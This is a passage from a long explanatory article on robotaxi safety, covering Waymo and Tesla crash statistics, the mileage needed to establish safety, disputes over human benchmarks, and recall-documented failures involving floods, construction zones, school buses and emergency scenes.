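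Tesla gives its staff more power. They can move a car a short distance forward or back, restart its systems or change its destination. They can also drive it as a last resort. According to Tesla's letter, they can take over only when the car is stationary or barely moving, and can drive it no faster than 10 miles an hour. Tesla says this lets a worker move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it.

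Motorhead, a blog critical of Tesla, found five reported crashes in which a remote worker was driving a Tesla robotaxi, three of them after Tesla began removing safety monitors in January 2026. In four of the five, the car had stopped or couldn't proceed by itself. More than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox since 2021 include no such case, partly because neither company lets remote staff drive this way. The crashes show that Tesla's cars have got stuck and needed a human driver, but measuring how often would require a count of every takeover.

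### Is the success only local?

A common complaint is that driverless cars work only where companies have prepared the streets for them. This is an accurate description of the service, which operates within set boundaries and relies on maps, test drives and remote staff.

The cars do more than memorize their streets. Most of what a car must respond to, such as a van parked across a bike lane, isn't on any map. Crews also move cones and close lanes overnight, so even a prepared city doesn't fully match its map each morning. Waymo's cars usually handle these changes, though they failed to on November 5. Tesla's supervised software also drives in towns that Tesla never mapped in detail, but with a person there to catch its mistakes.

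To refute the complaint that robotaxis work only in places they were prepared for, a company would have to send its cars to a town where it had never driven or made a map. It would have to do this without retraining the software on local recordings or assigning extra remote staff. Someone outside the company would choose the routes, including awkward ones, within the speeds and weather the system already handles elsewhere. The cars would have to drive with nobody at the wheel, make serious mistakes no more often than they do where they already operate, and ask for help about as often.

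Specialists would have to supervise the first round of such a test from inside the cars. Requests for help would give an early answer because they are much more common than crashes. If the cars request help once every 50 miles at home, the same rate would produce about 100 requests over 5,000 miles in the new town, enough to measure the rate there to within roughly 10%. Showing that serious crashes were as rare as at home would take far more driving.

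The evidence so far comes from prepared cities and is mixed. The Star reports that as Waymo expands, its cars keep encountering situations they have no script for. This would happen to any growing fleet, however well its software generalized, because cars that drive more miles encounter more unexpected situations. According to the Los Angeles Times, Waymo has reported fewer crashes per million miles each year since 2023, while adding cities. If the software performed much worse in every new city, the average would probably suffer. But new cities contribute few miles at first, so poor results there could easily go unnoticed in the average.

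Waymo has better evidence than this. It told Markey that it tracks requests for help by city and time of day, but it withheld the figures as trade secrets. If Nashville's cars asked for help about as often in their first month as San Francisco's did that month, on streets of similar difficulty, the software carried over well and the local preparation was mostly a precaution. A rate that started several times higher and fell over the following months would mean that the cars still depended on Waymo's engineers getting to know the city.

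## How safe are robotaxis, and how many miles does it take to know?

Waymo won't say how often its cars request help, but it publishes its driverless miles and a list of its crashes. Dividing crashes by miles gives a crash rate, and its reliability depends mostly on the number of crashes counted. Serious crashes are so rare that even a large fleet has few.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organization RAND, worked out how far a fleet would have to drive. They began with the most favorable case, in which nothing ever goes wrong. Let F be the chance of a failure, such as a death, in any one mile. The chance of completing a mile without one is R = 1 − F, and the chance of completing n miles is R^n, if the miles are independent. To rule out a rate as high as F with confidence C, the fleet must drive so far that a car with that rate would have had only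 a 1 − C chance of getting through unharmed. Setting R^n equal to 1 − C and solving for n gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

In 2013, 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven in the United States, so the chance of driving a mile without a death was about 0.9999999891. To show with 95% confidence that robotaxis are at least that safe, they would have to drive ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999999891) = −3.00 / (−1.09 × 10^(−8)), or about 275 million miles, without a death. At 95% confidence, dividing three by the death rate per mile gives nearly the same answer. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

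Real fleets do have failures, so Kalra and Paddock also asked how many miles it takes to measure a failure rate to within 20%. A random count of x deaths has a standard deviation of about √x, so a 95% interval extends 1.96√x on either side, or 1.96/√x as a share of the count. That share is 20% when x is (1.96/0.2)², or about 96 deaths. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would have 96 deaths after about 8.8 billion miles.

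| What the fleet has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no worse than people's, with no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% better than people's | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Measuring an injury rate to within 20% also takes 96 events. But reported injuries are 71 times as common as deaths, so a fleet has to drive only 1/71 as far to record 96 injuries as to record 96 deaths.

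A small safety advantage also takes far more miles to demonstrate than a large one. Showing that a fleet has 5% fewer deaths than human drivers, instead of 20% fewer, would take 215 billion miles.

When Kalra and Paddock wrote in 2016, Google's self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles, nearly all with a trained operator ready to take over. They concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving alone before putting cars on sale. A year later, Kalra (2017), in *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits*, told a congressional subcommittee that nobody had a proven, practical way to establish safety before sale. Waymo has since driven over 200 times as many miles as Google's cars had then, so some questions that could not be answered in 2016 now have answers.

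### Waymo's record through June 2026

Waymo compares its 271.3 million driverless miles with what average human drivers would have done over the same distance in the same places.

| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference | Waymo crashes, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer | 3 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer | 182 |
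| An airbag deploying in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer | 80 |

(The last column follows from the published rates and percentages.)

The injury rate is based on 182 crashes, enough to estimate it to within about 15% by the formula above, and the benchmark rate is more than five times as high. The serious-injury rate is less certain because it is based on only three crashes. A count of three is compatible with a long-run average of anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 over this distance. The benchmark predicts about 58, so if it is right, even an average of 8.8 would be about 85% lower.

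The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected from the benchmark, and two single-vehicle injury crashes, compared with 72. It had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169. These now make up almost half of its injury crashes, and even a careful driver has limited ability to avoid being hit from behind.

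### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The benchmark uses police crash records and estimates of miles driven, which states collect for each county. Waymo includes only passenger vehicles on the types of road it is comparing, and it leaves out freeways because its cars have driven few miles there. The results therefore don't cover the freeway driving that California stopped in November.

Waymo counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts only its own cars, so the comparable figure is 3.3. Using 1.9 would make robotaxis look about 1.7 times as dangerous as they are.

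Federal researchers estimate that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to police, so Waymo divides the recorded injury rate by 0.68, which raises it by nearly half. It doesn't correct the rates this way for crashes that cause serious injuries or set off airbags.

The last adjustment is for location. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. If robotaxis do 70% of their driving downtown, they should be compared with humans who do the same, whose average would be 4.8. Waymo makes this calculation for many small areas of each city.

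The benchmark can't be adjusted for the time of day, because the states' mileage figures are annual averages. Crash rates are generally higher late at night. If robotaxis do more of their driving at night than other cars do, the benchmark understates how often human drivers would crash at the same hours, and Waymo's true advantage is larger than it appears. If they do less, the advantage is smaller.

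### Disputes over the comparison

Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024, 219 in 2025 and 186 in 2026 up to early October, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). Waymo now drives many more miles there, which may explain the increase. Most of these crashes were minor. In 82 of the 186, the Waymo car was standing still, and over 80% caused no apparent injury. Across all its cities, 41% of the collisions that Waymo reports changed the speed of the vehicles by less than 1 mile an hour.

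The reports also include crashes that nobody blames on the robotaxi. In August 2026, for example, a driver in Denver rear-ended a Waymo car that the company says was yielding to a pedestrian. Police cited the driver for following too closely (Metzger, 2026, *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*). Waymo includes such crashes in its comparison because the human benchmark includes them too.

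The human benchmark includes a correction for unreported injuries, which raises it from about 2.6 to 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. The correction relies on a national estimate that may not fit Waymo's cities, as Waymo acknowledges. Without the correction, Waymo's rate is still 74% lower than the benchmark.

Robotaxis often travel empty between passengers and never have a driver who could get hurt, so they would cause fewer injuries even if they crashed as often as human-driven cars. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to everyone in a crash, including pedestrians and people in other vehicles, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the seat. The airbag figures are the better answer because they show the same 82% reduction as the injury figures, which means empty seats can't explain much of it.

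Critics can also say that the average human is too low a bar, since the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Waymo says that it is measuring the effect of its cars on roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. One can still make a rough estimate. In her testimony, Kalra put the share of fatal crashes involving alcohol, distraction or fatigue at up to 41.5%. If 40% of human injury crashes disappeared from the benchmark, Waymo's rate would be about 70% lower than what remained. (This borrows a share from fatal crashes and ignores the miles those drivers would take with them, so it is only a guide.)

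A harder objection to answer, which experts raised in the Los Angeles Times, is that the data reflect the restricted conditions in which robotaxis operate. Location weighting partly addresses this by comparing Waymo's cars with people driving in the same neighborhoods. But it doesn't show how the cars would perform elsewhere, and Waymo notes that its figures include little or no driving in snow.

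The count of three serious crashes is also in some doubt. In *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?*, Reyes (2026) went through the federal file for June 2025 to July 2026. The file lists one fatal crash involving a Waymo car and four entries that the company had labeled serious with hospitalization, which is already more than three in little over a year. The source is a Texas law firm's page and should be treated with caution.

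The two counts follow different rules. Waymo includes a crash in this category only if the police report describes someone as killed or incapacitated, and it marks the case as unknown until it has the report. It also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car. Those choices match the human data, but with so few events, reclassifying even a few crashes changes the percentage noticeably. If all four entries belonged in the category, the total would be seven, or 88% below the benchmark instead of 95%. Serious crashes are much rarer than the benchmark in either case.

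### Who else has checked

Waymo's own researchers designed this comparison, and the company has an interest in the result. But it lets anyone download the data and cites a peer-reviewed paper on the method. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues published that paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, applying the method to the first 56.7 million driverless miles. The reviewers didn't examine the figures for the roughly 215 million miles since, although Waymo says it still uses the same method.

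The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims against Waymo's cars with those against human drivers. Claims come closer to measuring blame than crash reports do, because victims can file them against a driver who injures them or damages their property. Over 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no bodily injury claims. Having no injury claims over that distance rules out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about 0.8 per million miles, so the study was too small to show much about injuries.

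A larger version covered 25 million miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims. When it compared Waymo with people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%. So Waymo's advantage doesn't come mainly from having newer cars.

The most independent study comes from IIHS, which insurers fund. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that the researchers read the federal descriptions of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles and kept the 22% they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. On that basis, over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The injury figure is almost identical to Waymo's 82%, although IIHS used a different method.

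The results agree less well for individual cities. On the IIHS measure, Waymo had 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and 35% fewer in San Francisco. It had 4% more in Austin, where IIHS called the sample relatively small. On Waymo's measure of injury crashes, San Francisco had the largest reduction of the four cities, at 90%.

Minor crashes and injuries can follow different patterns, but the human benchmark also affects the comparison. Waymo's injury rate is similar in San Francisco (0.67 per million miles) and Phoenix (0.56), but the benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. The percentage reduction in a city's injury rate therefore depends at least as much on the estimate for human drivers as on how the robotaxis perform.

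IIHS could study only Waymo, because Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage in a form that researchers can use. Companies must report their crashes to the federal regulator but not how far they drove. IIHS says the current reporting system offers no practical way to keep making this comparison as fleets grow.

### What the record shows about deaths

None of these studies settles whether robotaxis kill fewer people. Waymo's 271.3 million miles are nearly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's first calculation. At the 2013 national rate, one would expect about three deaths over that distance. Even if there had been none, the evidence would have fallen just short of 95% confidence that Waymo was no worse than the national average.

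But two fatal crashes involved Waymo cars in that period, each killing one person. A fleet as dangerous as the national average would have two deaths or fewer 43% of the time. Two deaths are compatible with a true rate anywhere from less than a tenth of the national rate to nearly two and a half times it. Under the version of Kalra and Paddock's formula that allows for failures, a fleet with two deaths would need to drive about 580 million miles to show that its rate was no worse than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

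Even the expected number is rough, because the national rate includes freeways, country roads and motorcycles. Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, saying it hasn't driven far enough.

The circumstances of the crashes are more informative than the number:

- On January 19, 2025, a speeding vehicle hit a line of cars waiting at a traffic light in San Francisco. One of them was an empty Waymo. The crash killed a passenger in another vehicle and a dog. According to Shaban, a reporter at NBC Bay Area, it was the first fatal collision in the United States to involve a vehicle with nobody in the driver's seat.
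- On September 14, 2025, in Tempe, Arizona, a motorcycle struck the left rear corner of a Waymo car that, by the company's account, had slowed to 8 miles an hour to turn right. A second vehicle then hit the rider. Reyes notes that police later connected a driver with a pending hit-and-run charge, which doesn't explain the first impact.
- On August 7, 2026, after the period that Waymo's figures cover, a driver in Dallas hit a man who was crossing the road. The impact threw him into the opposite lane and against a Waymo, as CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports. Waymo says its empty car had detected him and slowed, and touched him at about 5 miles an hour.

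The Los Angeles Times found that Waymo didn't appear to be at fault in any of the three, but Reyes cautions that early accounts are not final findings. The list may also grow. On November 16, a speeding truck hit two Waymo cars stopped at an intersection in Phoenix and left one person with life-threatening injuries, according to *Video shows crash with 2 Waymos in Arizona that injured 3*.

The national rate includes people killed when a driver who was not at fault hit them. If we excluded these Waymo crashes, which would bring the company's death count to zero, a fair comparison would also have to exclude those deaths from the human rate.

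Serious injuries give indirect evidence about deaths. If a fleet has a small fraction of the usual number of serious crashes, it will probably have fewer fatal ones too, since most deaths come from the same kinds of collision. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The first result is unsurprising, because software that doesn't speed and can't be drunk will rarely start the crashes that speeding and drinking cause. The second is more useful, but it comes from Waymo's own simulator, which has the weaknesses of simulated traffic.

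### Three kinds of Tesla miles

Tesla's figures are easier to mix up than Waymo's because Tesla has three groups of cars on the road, with a different person responsible in each.

| Kind of driving | Who can step in | Distance | Where the crashes appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless robotaxi | Remote staff only | 3.11 million miles, January 22 to October 18, 2026 | Federal file for automated driving, and Tesla's robotaxi report |
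| Monitored robotaxi | An employee in the car | Left out of Tesla's driverless total | The same federal file |
| Supervised driving | The person at the wheel | 9.48 billion miles in twelve months, in North America | Federal file for driver assistance, and a separate Tesla report |

In its October report on driverless cars, Tesla claims there were no injuries, airbag deployments or collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. It estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury collisions, 4.1 airbag deployments and 0.52 collisions with pedestrians or cyclists over the same distance.

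Kalra and Paddock's reasoning gives the chance of getting each of these zeros by luck. If an average driver would have had 4.1 airbag deployments, the chance of having none is e^(−4.1), or under 2%. The chance is about 0.01% for injuries and 59% for pedestrians and cyclists, so the zero for pedestrians and cyclists is very weak evidence of safety.

The injury result also depends on how Tesla counts. According to Tesla Mag, the company's tally includes injured people only from collisions in which the robotaxi made the first contact. In one excluded crash that Tesla describes, a vehicle knocked an SUV into a robotaxi waiting at a stop sign, and the SUV's occupant went to hospital. Waymo would count that crash. Tesla's rule would also exclude many of Waymo's front-to-rear crashes. The rule is misleading unless the human estimate leaves out the same kind of crash.

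Even with identical rules, 3.11 million miles would be too few to rank the two companies. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a fleet would average about two over that distance, and would have none about one time in eight.

Tesla's evidence has at least improved. In July, the company told investors that its driverless cars had gone 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents", according to Fox Business. By Tesla's later estimate of human performance, an average driver would be expected to have about one injury collision in that distance, with a one-in-three chance of none.

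The federal file for automated driving contains 43 reports of Tesla robotaxi crashes, up from 22 in July, according to AutoGuide. The median speed before the crash was 1 mile an hour. Dividing 43 by 3.11 million miles would give a misleadingly high crash rate, because the mileage excludes all driving with a monitor in the car, while some of the crashes happened with one. Comparing the reports with human crash rates is also misleading, because most human drivers would never report a bump at 1 mile an hour. Any headline saying that Tesla's robotaxis crash several times as often as human drivers may have either problem.

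For supervised driving, Tesla reports 1,579 major collisions, meaning ones in which an airbag or other restraint deployed. That is one per 6.0 million miles, compared with an estimated American average of one per 660,000 miles. Some of the counting rules are strict. Tesla attributes a crash to the system if it was on at any point in the five seconds before impact, even if the driver had taken over, and it includes crashes regardless of who was at fault.

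The ninefold advantage falls to threefold when the comparison is with people driving Teslas by hand, with automatic emergency braking and other aids switched on. This comparison is fairer because it removes differences in the cars and some of the differences between their owners. It still measures the combined performance of the software and the person watching it. Drivers may also use the system more on easy roads, and 58% of the miles in the October report were on highways.

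Motorhead, a blog critical of Tesla, argues that supervised driving is getting less safe. In federal filings for January to September, it found that crashes with airbag deployments had risen by 186% in a year on ordinary roads, to 414, and by 160% on highways, to 536. It says crashes grew faster than miles. Part of the increase in crashes per mile could come from a shift toward city driving, which rose from 36% to 42% of the total by the blog's own numbers. Cities produce more crashes per mile, so the average would have worsened even if the software had stayed the same. Checking whether the software became less safe would require miles and crashes for each type of road over the same months.

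Tesla's supervised cars have 0.17 major collisions per million miles. Waymo's cars have 0.05 crashes per million miles in which an airbag deploys in the Waymo car, and 0.29 in which one deploys in any vehicle. Either company can appear safer, depending on which Waymo figure is used. Neither comparison means much, because Tesla's cars had a human supervisor and drove mostly on highways, while Waymo's had nobody at the wheel and kept to city streets.

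### What an average can hide

Waymo argues that its cars couldn't have such a low crash rate if they failed to handle the challenging situations that people handle. This is right for hazards that its fleet meets regularly, such as drivers who run red lights, but a low crash rate doesn't show that the cars can handle rare ones.

Suppose a situation comes up once in 10 million miles, and the software injures someone in half of those encounters. Over 271.3 million miles, the fleet would encounter it about 27 times and have about 14 injury crashes. Those crashes would account for 0.05 of the 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, which is less than the uncertainty in that rate. If human drivers injured someone in only one in fifty such encounters, the software would be 25 times worse than people in this situation, but its overall record would still be 82% better than theirs.

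The formulas also treat each mile as an independent trial, but every car in a fleet runs the same software. A citywide power cut or a faulty update could cause problems for hundreds of cars on the same day, and years of safe driving are little help in predicting how bad that day would be.

An average over several years also combines results from retired software with results from software that has driven few miles. Waymo earlier reported 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million. The total is now about 80, so the next 200 million miles had about 46, or 0.23 per million. The rate seems to have halved, which the published average of 0.29 doesn't show, though part of the change could come from new cities or revised counting rules.

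This record is encouraging, but a new software update could still be less safe. Suppose Waymo drives 5 million miles a week and an update doubles the rate of injury crashes without engineers knowing. After about 13 million miles, or two to three weeks, the expected number of such crashes would be 18 instead of 9, and engineers would have roughly an 80% chance of distinguishing the increase from bad luck. If the update doubled only the rate of serious injuries, the same test would need about 800 million miles, or three years.

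Waymo requires each new version to pass the tests behind its safety case before release, rather than waiting for crashes to judge it. But those tests can only include dangers that someone has thought of or that the fleet has already encountered.

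## What still goes wrong in unusual road situations?

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded road with a 40-mile-an-hour speed limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed the car, but still drove in. Floodwater from Salado Creek swept the car away, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WSOC-TV's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026). Waymo's engineers had already searched the company's recordings for flooded roads, and in February the company had demonstrated a simulation of one.

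The details of such failures come mostly from recall filings. A company that finds a safety defect in its cars must report the defect and the remedy to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. For a robotaxi, the remedy is usually new software. The company writes the report, so readers get only its own explanation of the cause. But the filings also cover behavior that led to no crash, which crash statistics leave out. Streetsblog USA's opinion article *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026) points out that these statistics also omit cars that block bike lanes or emergency crews.

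### Water, poles and chains

Waymo restricted its fleet on the day of the flood, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars off fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). These limits shrink the operational design domain, but they don't make the software stop for deep water. Waymo was still developing the final remedy in May, when NHTSA (2026) asked it for an amended report describing it. Service in San Antonio was still suspended then, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026).

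Flooded fast roads are uncommon, but drivers in Texas know to expect flash floods. Waymo also had a warning on April 4, when another of its empty cars ended up in high water in San Antonio. The software did detect the hazard on April 20 but lacked a good rule for acting on an uncertain detection. If driving into deep water is 1,000 times as bad as stopping for a harmless puddle, a car should stop whenever the chance of deep water exceeds about 0.1%. But stopping on a fast road can cause a rear-end crash, which raises that threshold and may explain why the defect affected only higher-speed roads.

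Waymo had a similar problem in May 2024, when one of its cars hit a utility pole while pulling over in a Phoenix alley. Waymo said its software had given the pole too low a damage score, an estimate of how bad it would be to hit something, and that its map didn't mark the edge between the alley and the pole. Waymo recalled 672 cars and corrected both the score and the map. Utility poles are so common that a lack of examples can't explain the crash.

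NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo the same month, after reports of 22 incidents, according to the National Motorists Association's *Waymo recalls more than 1200 automated vehicles after minor crashes*. The incidents included collisions with gates, chains and parked vehicles, and the agency also looked into reports of cars entering construction sites, according to TechYes. A year later, Waymo recalled more than 1,200 cars because their software could let them hit chains, gates and similar barriers. NHTSA closed the investigation in July 2025, which suggests it accepted the fix. Chains are hard to detect even where they aren't rare, because they reflect few laser pulses.

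Tesla's Cybercab, a robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals, has had minor trouble with road surfaces. In August 2026, one with a safety monitor aboard drove into a large water-filled pothole in an Austin parking lot at 5 miles an hour. In September, another drove its passenger over a concrete edge in a parking lot, across the sidewalk and off the curb, at no more than 3 miles an hour. Neither caused an injury, according to AutoGuide, which mentions no fix for either. Water hides a pothole's depth, but curbs are common and visible. Lidar would measure a curb's height directly, though two incidents are too few to blame on Tesla's decision not to use lidar.

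### Tow trucks and traffic cones

Familiar things can also cause trouble when they are arranged oddly. In December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so it stuck out across two lanes. The pickup faced one way and moved another, and a Waymo car mispredicted its path and hit it. A few minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo updated its software and recalled 444 cars in February 2024 (Carrier Management, 2024). This situation was rare, but Waymo's later recalls over poles, gates, buses and floods had other causes.

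Closed freeway lanes are far more common, and Waymo has had more trouble with them. On April 11 and 19, 2026, its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix six times. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them. Then, on May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo gave two possible causes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The software could fail to recognize the construction zone, or it could give too much priority to avoiding another freeway hazard.

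The June update addressed both causes and made cars slow down whenever they might be in a construction zone. Waymo also gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one. Freeway driving resumed on June 25, but Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times between October 1 and November 6, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese report on the filings. Waymo tightened its operating limits on November 6, and three more cars entered a coned-off construction area on November 9.

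Those failures led to California's freeway ban and a second recall. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from them and was still working on a software fix on November 20, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

Road construction is common, and NHTSA had been asking about it since 2024. Crews arrange their cones differently at every site, so a car will keep meeting layouts that aren't in its training data. A person can tell that a line of cones means "keep out" without having seen that layout before, so the car's difficulty is partly a failure of understanding. Priorities are a separate problem, because a car can recognize a construction zone perfectly and still rank another hazard above it. For planned closures, reliable notices from road authorities could solve much of the problem without any learning, but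 they wouldn't help when a crew has only just started work.

### Officers and emergency crews

On May 8, 2026, an officer directing traffic stopped a Waymo car with a hand signal. Passing vehicles then hid the officer from the car's sensors. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026). Tiền Phong reports that Waymo found its software did not reliably keep following an officer's order while the officer was out of view.

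The software read a hand signal, which seems the harder part, but failed to retain the order. More recordings of officers wouldn't necessarily fix that. Waymo finished updating its cars on November 6. It knows of only one crash with this cause, so the lack of another since then is little evidence that the update worked.

On the day Waymo completed an update for hand signals at intersections, one of its cars tried to get past highway patrol vehicles during a traffic break. In a traffic break, officers direct traffic by how they drive rather than with hand signals.

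On July 8, 2026, NHTSA wrote to all developers of driverless systems about a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. NHTSA (2026) rejected rarity as an excuse, writing that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases,'" but it named no company and did not say how many incidents had occurred.

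In a letter, NHTSA demanded that developers immediately put resources into a fix and said it would schedule meetings by the end of July to hear their solutions. The letter mentioned the agency's enforcement powers but wasn't a recall or a new rule. On July 30, NHTSA announced a partnership to develop a national performance standard and invited public comments on guidance about emergency crews, among other topics. Members of Congress have introduced a bill that would require emergency hotlines and a way to keep robotaxis out of marked areas, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026).

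The problem had not gone away by September 14, when an empty Waymo car got in the way of a fire engine trying to enter a hotel driveway in Austin. A person had to intervene, according to AutoSpies' *Austin Waymo Forces Stand Off With Fire Truck* (2026). Without a public count of such incidents, it is impossible to tell whether they have become less common per mile.

Streetsblog USA proposes that manufacturers list the situations in which ordinary traffic rules may conflict with emergency directions, and demonstrate what their cars do in each one. Manufacturers would also show what happens when the software has low confidence. Koopman's objection to lists of hazards applies here too, but any such list would include fire engines and hand signals, so this testing could catch many of the failures that NHTSA complains about.

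### School buses

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stay there until it has finished loading. Waymo's software knew to stop for these buses, but a separate feature told it not to hold up priority vehicles, which also included school buses. The two instructions came into conflict after Waymo changed something else, as the company explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025):

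1. On August 20, 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do.
2. With these predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus could wrongly conclude that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle.
3. The car then drove on to clear the way, past the flashing lights and the extended stop sign.

The release reached much of the fleet in mid-September, and Waymo dates the first known case to September 22. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17. Waymo's engineers identified the fault that month, and between November 5 and 17 the company installed software that gives higher priority to staying stopped for the bus.

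By late November, the Austin school district had documented 19 passings. In one, a student was still in the road, according to a district letter quoted in Government Technology. Waymo attributed 12 citations to the fault, so the fault may not explain every case. District officials said at least five passings came after Waymo's update, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. The update took 12 days to reach the whole fleet, so some of those cars may not have had it yet. But that delay can't explain the passings in January, by which time the district had counted 23, according to Education Week (2026).

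The National Transportation Safety Board investigated another incident, on January 12, 2026, in which a Waymo car passed a loading school bus. Its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a cause other than the earlier software fault. The Waymo car, which was empty, was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove on past the extended stop signs.

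On November 9, 2026, NHTSA announced a recall query covering 2,895 cars to review whether the fix was adequate. The agency found that most of the reported incidents had happened after the fix. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Schools were closed for part of that time, but the Austin bus in the January case had cameras that record passing vehicles. If other buses there have them too, repeated violations would be hard to miss. Waymo's cars have probably improved, though only after several more months of failures.

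School buses are a poor example of the long tail because they run every school day and the law specifies exactly what drivers must do around them. Waymo's earlier software had the feature for priority vehicles but didn't make this mistake, so a shortage of recorded buses can't have caused it. An improvement to one part of the system exposed a bad rule in another part, much like the "seesaw problem" that Liu describes.

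### Children and school zones

On September 23, 2026, NHTSA received a petition alleging that Tesla robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The agency opened file DP26010 on October 9 to consider it. The review is not yet a formal investigation, according to UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools* (2026), and it doesn't mean that Tesla has broken any rule. NHTSA has until about January 21, 2027 to deny the petition or grant it, which would start a defect investigation.

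The petition covers an estimated 1,000 Model Y and Cybercab robotaxis. According to AutoSpies' *NHTSA Opens Probe For Tesla Robotaxis Speeding And Ignoring School Zones* (2026), the file lists one report made to NHTSA and three from social media, and the petitioner supplied links to three videos. None of this material mentions a crash or an injury, and it is thin evidence about a whole fleet. If the allegation proves true, though, rarity would not explain the failures, because school zones have signs and operate at predictable times.

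A car can also hit a child while driving under the speed limit. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car struck a girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. By Waymo's account, she ran out from behind a tall SUV, and the car braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before it hit her. NHTSA opened an investigation five days later. Driving instructors warn learners about children running out between parked cars, so the main question is whether the car should have been going slower at that time and place.

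### Moving again after a collision

The most serious robotaxi failure happened after a crash. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but ran her over and stopped on top of her. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise's software had mistaken the collision for an impact on the side of the car. Pulling over after a minor side impact is often sensible, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash, but any movement is dangerous when a person is under the car. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay still after a collision like this one. Cruise stopped its driverless service soon after the crash and never carried passengers without a driver again before General Motors closed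 the company, so the fix was never really tested.

Cruise estimated that, without the update, a crash with a similar risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet could therefore wait years for a second example to learn from. But a car doesn't need examples of this exact crash if it treats every collision that might involve a person the same way and stays put until someone has checked. Grouping situations like this leaves fewer rare ones to learn separately, though some cars will block traffic after harmless bumps.

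### One cause, many cars

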